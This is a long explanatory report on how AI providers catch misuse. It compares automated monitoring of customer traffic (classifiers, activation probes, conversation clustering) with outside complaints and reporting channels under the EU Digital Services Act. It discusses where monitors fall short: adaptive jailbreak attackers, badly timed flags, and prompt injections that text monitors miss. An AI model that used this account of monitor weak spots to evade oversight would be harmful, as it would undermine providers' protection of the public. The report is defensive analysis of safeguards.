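# Automated monitoring and outside reports as ways for AI providers to catch misuse

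## The two ways a provider can learn of misuse

Most people who use a large AI model reach it over the internet, while the model itself runs in a data centre. This is called a hosted model. The provider is the company that runs the model, on computers it owns or rents, and gives or sells access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers. Each publishes rules, often called an acceptable use policy, that prohibit uses such as writing malware or running scams.

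A provider can enforce rules like these only if it can find out who breaks them, and it has two ways to do so. In proactive monitoring, software checks what customers send and receive before anyone has complained. In complaint-driven enforcement, the provider investigates an account after a user, a victim, another company, a researcher or an authority alleges misuse. The two methods differ in what starts the inquiry. An investigator responding to a report may well run the same software over the account's history that a monitoring system would have run, but the case is still complaint-driven because nobody would have looked without the report.

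Outsiders have long found it hard to learn how much providers use either method. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) described enforcement by AI companies as unclear and reported little sign that they would share figures. It also noted that researchers had studied content moderation much more thoroughly on social media than on AI platforms, which is one reason so much of the useful evidence comes from older industries.

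### Who can see what

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it or builds it into a product, and the end user who sends the queries. Any of them can misbehave, and each sees a different part of what happens.

The consumer app is the simple case. Someone opens an account with the provider and types into its website or phone app. The provider has the conversation, uploaded files and account details in one place, and no other company is involved.

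Providers see individual users less clearly when a business customer's software sends requests to the model through a programming interface (an API). For example, a homework-help company with ten thousand pupils may send all their questions under a single API key, the secret code that identifies the paying customer. Only the company then knows which pupil asked what, unless it passes along an identifier for each pupil to the provider. The pupils may also not know whose model is answering them.

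In the last arrangement, a cloud company resells the model. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both offer other firms' models, including Anthropic's Claude. The cloud company has the customer's identity and billing records, while the developer may see little of the traffic, depending on the contract. Ansari notes that on Vertex AI, the log of requests and responses for these partner models goes into a database table that the customer owns. Google also runs its own abuse monitoring on the service, with a special tier for some Claude models. The cloud company may therefore be better placed than the developer to notice misuse.

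None of these arrangements firmly ties an account to a person. All four vendors in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) can identify the calling account and trace requests to it, but Ansari distinguishes this from the fuller identity checks that banks must make. A determined user can also spread requests over many accounts. Ansari rated the mechanism against twelve combinations of adversary type and capability. It was adequate in two, partial in two and inadequate in two, and did not apply in the other six.

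In the following pages, "customer traffic" means prompts, files and outputs, along with the account data attached to them. This material is sensitive. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study that used real API traffic, published only aggregates and withheld prompts, outputs, account identifiers, internet addresses and API keys. In proactive monitoring, software scans customer traffic, nearly all of which belongs to people who have done nothing wrong.

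### Police patrols and fire alarms

The United States Congress faces a similar choice when it checks whether government agencies do the work it gives them as the law intended. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) gave the two methods their still-used names, police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative, both to find violations and to discourage them (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2026). The yearly budget hearings are an example. In a fire alarm system, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violations and seek a remedy. Congress then looks where someone has complained.

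McCubbins and Schwartz thought that Congress rarely used patrols because alarms took less of its effort, whereas other observers had seen the scarcity of patrols as neglect. Patrolling means reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings, and most of that effort goes on agencies that turn out to be doing nothing wrong. Under an alarm system, interest groups do the watching. In Magazinnik's summary of the argument, in the MIT lecture slides *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators want credit from voters and want to avoid blame, and alarms let them spend their time only on matters that somebody cares about.

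Is that a saving, or has the bill just gone to someone else? Partly the latter. Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, a study of an environmental treaty between the United States, Canada and Mexico, says plainly that alarms shift the cost of searching from governments to private actors. But some of the searching costs nothing extra, because people come across the information while doing something else. Those who fish a river notice when the water goes bad. The treaty let any resident or group in the three countries complain that a government was failing to enforce its own environmental law, and so gave what they had noticed somewhere to go. (They did not use it much: forty-three complaints in about nine years.)

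Raustiala also points out that the distinction between patrols and fire alarms concerns where information comes from and leaves open what anyone does with it. Kamarck (2016), in *Congressional Oversight*, recounts that in March 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported serious problems with scheduling and backlogs at the Veterans Health Administration. A year later, news outlets and an inspector general disclosed long waits for care and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists, and Congress investigated and passed a law. The Congressional Research Service uses the later episode as an example of a fire alarm, but a patrol had already reported problems the year before. An automatic flag on an account likewise only gives a provider information, and somebody still has to act on it.

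Saving labour is a weaker reason for an AI provider to rely on alarms than it was for Congress. Kamarck counts about 7,200 staff in the offices of members of Congress, against some 2.7 million civilian employees and 1.5 million military personnel in the executive branch, so congressional patrols can only check samples. An AI provider can use software to check every message and have people review what it flags. The argument against patrolling then rests less on labour than on privacy and the risk of wrongly accusing people.

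Alarms have weaknesses too, and the later literature is mostly about them. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, observe that outsiders who can report can also mislead, so whoever receives a report needs to know something about the sender's motives. They also list the agent's own account of itself as a source of information. A business customer that polices its end users and tells the provider what it finds is a similar source. It is well informed but has a reason to keep quiet. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, define a good alarm as a notice that is easy to perceive, reliable and takes the recipient almost no effort, and then describe how alarms fall short. Students complain about grades that are too low but never about grades that are too high, so complaints give a lopsided picture. A reporter with extreme views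 may sound the alarm so often that people stop listening. And in elections, they argue, a challenger's accusations help voters only if voters can check them with almost no effort. A provider can easily check an accusation of misuse if it still has the conversation.

### Who would notice

Outside reports depend on someone noticing the harm and knowing whom to tell. This is easy enough in Congress's case, since a citizen whose claim an agency has refused knows about the refusal and which agency sent it. It is nearly as easy on social platforms, where a post usually has a button for reporting it nearby, but even there reporting works imperfectly. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) describes interviews with 25 social media users who had flagged content. They felt strongly that platforms must offer the option, but they did not fully understand what happens after a flag because platforms explain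 so little of the procedure.

The victim of a misused AI model usually sees only the result, such as an email, a picture or an infected computer, which has no button for reporting it to the provider. Only the customer and the provider can see the conversation that produced it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) makes the general point that outsiders typically cannot audit a closed deployment because they have no access to what happens inside it. To report misuse to the right provider, a victim has to know that an AI was involved and whose it was. How easily victims can know this varies a good deal across six kinds of misuse.

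| Misuse | Who suffers the harm | Can the victim know that an AI played a part? | Can the victim know which AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware writing | Owners of the infected machines, who may not notice for months | Rarely; the code looks like other code | Only if the malware contacts a hosted model as it runs, or the attacker leaves records behind |
| Scam scripts | The people who lose money | They can guess; fluent writing proves nothing | Almost never |
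| Weapons questions | Nobody yet | There is no victim at the time of the question | No |
| Sexual images of real people | The person in the picture | Often, once the picture turns up, since that person never posed for it | Sometimes, from a watermark or from where the picture appeared |
| Uploads of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | The child in the picture | No; the upload is invisible from outside | No |
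| Planning violence | The intended targets | Hardly ever beforehand | Afterwards, if police find the chats on a phone |

The sexual images row is the only one where the victim is likely both to discover the harm and to suspect an AI, and even then finding the provider takes some luck. In the other rows, someone other than the victim has to raise the alarm. A security researcher who takes malware apart may find a provider's address in the code, or a relative may see the user's screen. These people are fewer than the victims and most of them are specialists, whereas anyone fishing in Raustiala's river could see the trouble. With weapons and planned violence, victims can raise the alarm only after the attack. To learn of the danger earlier, a provider has to monitor the traffic or hope that somebody close to the user speaks up.

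The table supports using outside reports alongside monitoring, because in two of the rows the victim knows something that the traffic does not contain. A scam script can read exactly like an honest sales letter, but the person who paid and got nothing can tell them apart. Likewise, a provider looking at a request for a sexual image of a named adult cannot see whether that adult agreed to it, but the adult can tell the provider immediately.

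### Counting right and wrong answers

Comparing the two methods requires more than one measure of how well each works. In an invented example, a provider has 1,000 accounts, 50 of which are involved in misuse, and one of the methods identifies 60 accounts as suspect. Each account then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is involved in misuse and whether the method identified it.

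| | Misusing the model | Not misusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Picked out | 40 caught | 20 wrongly flagged |
| Not picked out | 10 missed | 930 rightly left alone |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are misusing the model, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate, which engineers call recall, is the share of misusing accounts that the method flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, 20 of 950, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are misusing the model, 40 of 60, or about 67%.

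People often confuse the share of honest customers who are flagged with the share of flags that are wrong. Here, both figures come from the same 20 wrongly flagged accounts. About one in fifty honest customers comes under suspicion, while one in three of the flags an employee reviews is wrong. The gap between the two figures widens quickly as misuse gets rarer, even if the method itself gets no worse.

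The same calculations apply to messages as well as accounts, and to outside reports as well as automated monitoring. If outsiders report 6 accounts, and 5 of them are among the 50 misusing the model, the reports have a precision of 83% and a detection rate of 10%. A false report from a malicious competitor counts as a false positive, as does an account the software flags by mistake.

A real provider can see only part of the table, though. It can review the 60 flagged accounts and learn roughly how they divide into 40 and 20, but it has no particular reason to review the other 940. The 10 missed accounts are among those, and without that number the provider can't calculate its detection rate or its base rate.

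## How automated monitoring of customer traffic works

A monitoring system is a series of checks, each more expensive to run than the one before. Cheap software scans everything that customers send and receive, a larger model checks the small part that gets flagged, and people review whatever is still in doubt. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an outline of their system. The outlines share most stages but differ on how soon a person steps in and how much warning a customer gets.

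### One conversation, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a man opens an account on a provider's chat app, uploads a photograph of a supplier's invoice, and asks for a polite letter telling the supplier's customers to pay into a new bank account. Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters also send exactly this letter.

Software checks the photograph by hash matching. It computes a hash, a short number that serves as the file's fingerprint, and looks for it in a database of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes this check for images that people upload to products Anthropic runs itself. Hash matching does not analyze what a picture shows, so it finds only pictures that somebody has already identified and listed, and misses new ones. The invoice matches nothing in the database and goes through.

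Classifiers then score the request. A classifier is a model that takes in content and outputs a score for one or more kinds of violation. Microsoft's classifiers on Azure OpenAI, its service for selling OpenAI's models to businesses, cover four categories of harm, including hate, sexual content and violence, and assign a severity level. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, some of which have only been given instructions while others have had extra training. The company can run several at once during a conversation, each for a different type of harm. The man's request might get a middling score for fraud.

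Providers also need to check the reply, since a harmless-looking question can produce a harmful answer. Software can score the reply piece by piece as the model writes it and cut it off partway. But nothing in the text of this letter looks wrong, so a provider that checked only the text would let it through.

The man's account is more likely than anything else to give him away. The provider knows when he opened it, which card pays for it, which device and country he connects from, and how much he sends. Any one of these signals would mean little, because honest people travel, share cards and send many requests. But an innocent explanation is hard to think of if the same card pays for five accounts that have together produced two hundred letters about changed bank details on behalf of sixty suppliers.

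Providers combine such signals into a score that builds up over time. Microsoft calls this stage "abuse pattern capture" in its description of abuse monitoring on Azure. The score depends on how often the classifiers find harmful content in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, whether it is increasing, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards, known as jailbreak attempts, count as a sign of intent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) likewise describes tools that analyse behaviour as well as content. They include classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

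If the man's score crosses the threshold, Azure usually has another AI model check whether the earlier stages got it right. A Microsoft employee may read the material if that model is not confident enough or is unavailable. The employee must use a secured workstation and get a manager's approval, and must be located in the European Economic Area if the service is hosted there. OpenAI describes sending flagged accounts and conversations more directly to trained staff, who read the surrounding messages and look at behaviour over time because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. The staff can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case on for a longer investigation.

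The companies also differ in how they treat customers they find at fault. Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. If nothing changes, Microsoft may suspend or terminate the customer's access. OpenAI aims to cut off access as soon as it decides that a user's offence merits a ban. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

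Much of this difference probably comes from who the customers are. An Azure customer may be a firm with thousands of end users, only one of whom is misbehaving, and suspending the firm would cut off all of them. Microsoft therefore gives business customers a list of their own potentially abusive users. It builds the list from the user information that customers send with their API calls, so the list would be of little use to a firm that sends everything under one key, like the homework-help company.

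### Whether to check now or later, one message or a whole account

A check that runs during the conversation can stop a harmful answer before anyone receives it, but it has to finish in a fraction of a second and can't take into account what the user does next. A later check can use a slower model and the whole history, but the answer has already gone out. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. Closing a spam operation the next day still prevents most of the spam, but nobody can take back stolen data. Microsoft runs both kinds of check on Azure. Its content filter works on each request, and Microsoft does not store prompts or outputs for that purpose. Its abuse monitoring looks for patterns across many requests.

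Whether to check individual messages or whole accounts depends partly on how much context is needed. Harm spread over many harmless-looking requests is harder to see than harm in a single request, which OpenAI gives as a reason for looking at patterns within long conversations and across separate ones.

The more of a customer's traffic a system checks, the more chances it has to flag that customer wrongly. If a check wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a customer who sends a thousand innocent messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag. Real errors are not independent, since someone who writes crime novels will set off the same classifier repeatedly. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is measured per message, conversation or account, and published studies use various units.

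### A second model or a probe

A text monitor is a second language model that reads the main model's inputs and outputs. The provider can easily adjust it by describing a new kind of violation in ordinary language, but it is expensive to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a monitor about as capable as the main model could double the cost of the service.

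The cheaper alternative is a probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry its working representation of the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest version, a linear probe, software multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

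p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Engineers find w and b by training on conversations already labeled harmful or harmless.

A linear probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the main model has to compute anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Google's open Gemma models. A linear probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate text monitor needs about 8 billion, some twenty thousand times as many.

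Probes need access to the model's activations, which only a company that runs the model has, so a business customer that wants to check its own users through an API has to monitor text instead. Each probe is also trained on one set of examples for one policy, and generally has to be retrained when the policy changes.

### What each version of one system cost

Anthropic has measured several versions of its constitutional classifiers, so the effect of each change can be seen. These filters guard mainly against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, which engineers use to generate synthetic training examples. The original system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system raised the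 refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in stages. They began with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the question, because a reply can look innocent until it is read alongside what the user asked. This increased the computation needed by half. They then put a smaller model in front, which passed only about a tenth of the traffic to the larger classifier. Finally, they replaced the small model with a linear probe. When the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

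| Version | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious breaches found by testers | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

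The original design added roughly 24% to the cost of running the model, while the last version adds less than 1%.

There is less evidence on security. A "serious breach" here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The original design clearly did worst, but the other three rows are based on only two, five and one breaches, so chance could easily change their order. The researchers also changed the questions and the prize money between rounds. No tester in the paid programme found a single method that got answers to all eight questions from either of the last two versions. Experts outside the programme found such methods for the version with the small model in front, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

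The refusal figure for the last version comes from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which the software scored live traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on for a closer look, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 in every million exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% of a year earlier. But their rebuild of the original design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture can't account for much of the drop. Some of the exchanges the system would have refused may have been real requests for help with a weapon, so 0.05% is not a false-positive rate.

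### Probes against hacking

Requests about hacking are harder to sort than requests about nerve agents, because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Google DeepMind and a newer company, Reflection AI, have built probes for this problem.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two score thresholds to sort prompts sent to the company's Gemini model. The software passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. When the language model decided about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. In one comparison, the combination did better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

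They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because the probes averaged their scores over the whole text. If fifty harmful tokens sit in a document of fifty thousand, they barely change the average. The researchers designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches instead, and these worked better on long texts. Good results on other kinds of unfamiliar traffic, such as conversations with many turns, also required more varied training data. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

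Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe came out in November 2026. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it on the activations of the company's own model, Beam (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, very few by current standards, and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score also reflects earlier messages. They used about a million labelled "chunks" for training, each a single request, action or explanation in a long session where an AI agent uses tools. Because they labelled chunks instead of whole sessions, the probe learned to locate harm within a session.

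The researchers set the probe's alarm threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set, then ran the probe on 6,282 new sessions. It caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks. A text monitor built on Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7% at the same setting. The probe's false-positive rate on the harmless sessions in the new set was 5.44%.

The comparison favours the probe in two ways. First, a language model produced all the labels through a long series of questions about each chunk, and the probe had a million examples of that procedure's output, while Kimi K3 had a written policy and one attempt per chunk. Second, the researchers did not score chunks for which the labelling procedure gave no clear answer, which removed many of the cases that a human reviewer would also find hard.

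In the same study, the text monitors did better than the probe on standalone requests at low false-alarm rates. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and the text monitors flagged between 0% and 0.09%, though the text monitors scored each session as a whole and the probe scored every token. The probe looks strongest in long agent sessions, where running a text monitor at every step costs the most.

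The probe also did well against recorded attacks. An automated attacker had succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of its attempts, and counting flagged attempts as blocked lowered that to 0.56%. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. But the attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to learn the probe's weak spots.

Alfano and colleagues measured how much the probe slows the service when 64 people use the model at once on four graphics processors. Output fell by 0.6% when the probe ran on a fifth processor of its own. When it shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The 0.6% figure leaves out the price of the fifth processor, which increases the number of processors by a quarter.

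### Flags at the wrong moment

A monitor can be good at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones and still raise the alarm at the wrong point. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi built a test at Oxford to measure this, described in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), and ran 17 monitor configurations on it. The test has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. A single model wrote nearly all of the text. In some transcripts, the user pursues a harmful goal over several requests. In others, the user is innocent, and the harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email (prompt injection).

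The usual overall score for a monitor is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged what the agent was doing reached about 0.95 on the harmful users and 0.99 on the injections.

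The AUC doesn't depend on when the flag came. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the goal, and gave credit only if the first flag fell inside that window. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails out the stolen data at message 68. A first flag at either message earns credit, but one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

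The results were much worse by this measure for the harmful users. The best monitor used one model to quote suspicious passages and another to score the quotes. It flagged 93% of the harmful transcripts, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 50%. The monitors that judged the agent's actions ranged from 33% to 50%. Nearly all the misplaced flags came early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm in themselves.

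How much this matters depends on what a provider does with a flag. If software automatically cuts off flagged conversations, an early flag stops people who have not yet done anything wrong, so the timing results are a problem. If an investigator reads the whole account the next day, it makes little difference whether the flag is on message 12 or message 25. The benchmark also penalizes monitors that react to the user before the agent acts. One monitor, which read the full conversation for its overall intent, got a timing score of only 17%, largely because it flagged the user's harmful request just before the agent began to comply. That flag would still be useful to a provider looking for customers who misuse its model.

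Refusals also raise the question of whether monitors should flag attempts that cause no harm. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where the harm would have begun. On most of the models tested, the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as errors because nothing harmful happened. Microsoft, however, treats repeated jailbreak attempts as evidence against a customer, and presumably some of those attempts fail.

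Banning accounts automatically can punish the victims of injections. The monitor that looked for harmful intent across the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96 on the harmful users but 0.52 on the injections, which is close to chance. Even when a monitor flags an injection correctly, the owner of the flagged account is the victim.

### Finding misuse that nobody has defined

Classifiers and probes are built to detect kinds of harm that someone anticipated. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool for finding harms that no one anticipated. It sorts large numbers of conversations into groups, and analysts look for groups that should not be there.

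In Clio, a model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic or the user's task, leaving out private details. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and a standard method called k-means uses these numbers to group similar descriptions. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and the system arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts can therefore look for patterns without reading the conversations.

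In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so a provider can afford to repeat the run whenever it releases a new feature or an election approaches. Anthropic used Clio in such periods.

Clio led to at least one enforcement action, against a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. The accounts looked suspicious only as a group, because each conversation resembled ordinary writing work. Analysts also used Clio to check the classifiers, by comparing each group's topic with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. A harmless topic with many flags, or a worrying one with few, shows where a classifier needs work. But grouping works best for misuse that many people commit or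 one person commits many times. A single dangerous question from one user falls below the minimum group size, so it doesn't appear in the results. The published analysis also left out business customers, including everyone who used the API.

Later work has mostly tested the privacy of such systems. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from Clio's summaries, and *CanaryBench* (2026) tests summaries of grouped conversations for leaks. Both bear on whether a provider can promise that the results won't reveal anyone's chats.

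### From test results to live traffic

The 93.1% from the Iris test doesn't show that a provider using the probe would catch about 93% of hacking misuse. In a test, researchers know how many harmful items there are because they put them there. A provider has no such count for live traffic, and a shadow deployment doesn't supply one because it records only flags.

The harmful items in a test usually come from paid testers, outside vendors or other AI models, and real offenders may write differently. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe performed worse on material from actual deployment than on synthetic sessions, at the same thresholds. The false alarm rate also depends on the sessions tested. The same probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test, which included difficult security work, and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

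People who want to misuse a model will also try again when something blocks them. Kramár and colleagues say their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overstate real safety, since no list of forbidden goals is complete and a real adversary can do something new. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, partly because companies change their models and products too fast for anyone to collect systematic data.

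So a provider has to decide whether its filters are good enough without knowing their detection rate. Anthropic recently decided that its own were not good enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". In the passage, which CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes at length, Amodei says the classifiers fell short of the standard that more capable models require, but he gives no figure for the standard or the shortfall.

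## How reports reach a provider and what it can do with them

A report usually concerns something that has already left the provider's computers, such as a picture on a website or a letter in somebody's inbox. The hard part of acting on a report is tracing that item to the account that made it. Receiving the report, deciding how urgent it is, checking the claim, taking action and writing back are routine.

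### Who reports, and where

Reports are easiest to handle when they come from users who can point to the problem. OpenAI puts reporting options in ChatGPT and in the GPT Store, its public directory of "GPTs" (versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files). A report made there shows the company exactly which item the user means. OpenAI also has a general web form. Its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes a form for reporting illegal content and a portal for authorities. Authorities need a government credential to register, and OpenAI asks them to write in English.

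Outsiders bring other kinds of material. A bank's fraud team may have the account number from a scam letter, and investigators at another AI company may have a list of email addresses from a network they have just banned. Security researchers bring malware samples. Police may have a suspect's phone and the legal power to demand records. Journalists bring examples, and their publication date tends to make the provider act faster.

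A poor channel can lose reports that people were willing to make. In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the complaint is partly that users who recognised scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had no adequate tools for reporting them. The Commission suggests that Meta let users easily report such advertisements in large numbers and exchange warnings with trusted third parties, including banks. (Meta can still contest the finding.)

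### Sorting, checking and acting

The provider then has to decide which reports to read first. A report of a child in danger comes before one about a chatbot that imitates a brand, and a hundred complaints about the same chatbot are handled as one case.

OpenAI first checks reported content against its own rules. Staff assess it under the applicable law only if it passes that check and the reporter has alleged something illegal. This order saves work because a provider's rules forbid a good deal that is legal, and a reviewer who finds a breach does not need to work out, for example, whether the content is defamatory under Austrian law.

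A report about a public chatbot can be quick to check, because the reviewer can try the chatbot. Someone who reports a letter or picture found elsewhere is often guessing that an AI made it, and is even less sure which provider's AI it was.

What a provider can do also depends on where the item is. OpenAI can disable the link to a shared conversation, block a search result, restrict a GPT to its creator, or remove it from the store. It closes accounts for repeated violations and for the worst ones, such as uploading CSAM. Human reviewers handle the appeals. If the item is an email in a stranger's inbox, the provider can't take it down and can act only against the user's account.

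The people interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets* wanted to know what happens after someone flags content, but a provider that tells the reporter everything can expose somebody else. Suppose a man sends in a letter his former wife wrote to a court and alleges misuse. If the provider replies that it has acted against her account, he learns that she has one.

### Working back to an account

Suppose the fraudster's letter from the earlier example, about a supplier's new bank account, got past every automated check. A customer pays into the account, the real supplier asks where the money is, and the customer's bank suspects that an AI wrote the letter. The letter doesn't name the AI's provider, so the bank has to guess which provider to contact or write to several.

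If the bank guesses right, the provider can search its stored outputs for sentences from the letter. But the model writes similar sentences for honest suppliers, so the search may turn up dozens of user accounts. The new bank account number is a much better search term because hardly anyone else would have typed it. Searching for it leads to the fraudster if he included it in his request, but finds nothing if he asked for a template and filled in the number afterwards. Phone numbers, web addresses and cryptocurrency wallets work the same way, as long as the provider still has the text.

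Some reports come with better evidence than this.

| What the reporter has | What it can identify | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a shared conversation | The conversation and its account | It exists only if the user chose to share |
| A listing in a public chatbot directory | The chatbot and its creator | Other people's private chats with it stay hidden |
| A provenance record: signed data in a file, naming the tool that made it | Usually the tool, sometimes the time | A screenshot leaves it behind, and many websites strip it out |
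| A watermark: a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself | Usually the company whose model made it | Heavy editing can damage it, and a reader needs the right detector |
| A copy close enough to match the provider's logs | The conversation and its account | The provider has deleted the record, or someone has altered the copy |
| An API key inside a piece of malware | The paying account | The attacker may have stolen the key |

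A victim can use the provenance record or the watermark to identify which company to write to, but that company still needs a log to find the customer. For pictures, it could keep a fingerprint of each image it generates and compare the reported picture with those. The fingerprint has to tolerate resizing and compression, because an exact fingerprint changes completely when a single pixel changes.

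A scam email usually has none of these. It is plain text, so copying it into a mail program leaves any attached record behind. Engineers can watermark text by nudging the model's choice of words, but the pattern can only be detected statistically, and a short email has too few words for a reliable test. Rewriting the email also weakens the pattern.

Malware is harder to trace to a model's output. A programmer may ask the model for a few functions, rename the variables and combine the result with other code. Compiling the program into processor instructions then discards the comments and normally most of the names. The file a researcher finds on an infected machine may therefore share no searchable line with what the model wrote. Malware that contacts a hosted model while running is easier to trace because it has to carry a key, and the provider can look up the key's owner. If the attacker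 stole the key, the lookup identifies another victim instead of the attacker.

If a provider can't trace a report, it can still use the description of the new scam to search for similar ones with its monitoring software, but the report then serves only as a lead for automated monitoring.

### What an Article 16 notice can reach

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to let any person or organisation send an electronic notice about a specific item they consider illegal. Hosting services are those that store information provided by users, at the users' request. The notice should explain why the item is illegal, give its exact location, such as a web address, and include the sender's name, email address and a statement of good faith. People who report child sexual abuse material may leave out their names. The service must confirm receipt, decide with care,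 and tell the sender the outcome and how to contest it. It must send these replies "without undue delay", but Article 16 sets no number of days.

A host is generally not liable for illegal material its users store as long as it doesn't know about the material. A notice counts as knowledge if the host can tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal. The host must then act promptly or risk liability.

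Article 22 of the DSA requires online platforms to handle notices from "trusted flaggers" first. A national regulator can grant this status to an organisation, such as a child protection hotline, that has expertise in a kind of illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. The organisation can lose the status if too many of its notices are flawed. The rule covers only online platforms, which the DSA defines as hosts that also spread users' material to the public. A directory of custom chatbots plausibly fits that definition, but a private conversation doesn't.

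How much of a chatbot service counts as hosting is disputed. The clearest case is a GPT in OpenAI's store, since a user wrote its instructions and the company stores them and offers the result to others. A conversation that a user has published through a link is nearly as clear a case, at least for the part the user wrote. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT as a whole is a hosting service, partly because it stores what users type. They also argue that search engines are hosts, a point the DSA leaves unclear and scholars disagree about.

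It is also debatable whether the liability shield covers text that a company's own model writes at a user's request, because the shield protects hosts from liability for what third parties store. A contribution to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholarship, acknowledges this objection but still favours treating AI providers like hosts. They would take on notice procedures and risk duties in exchange for the shield.

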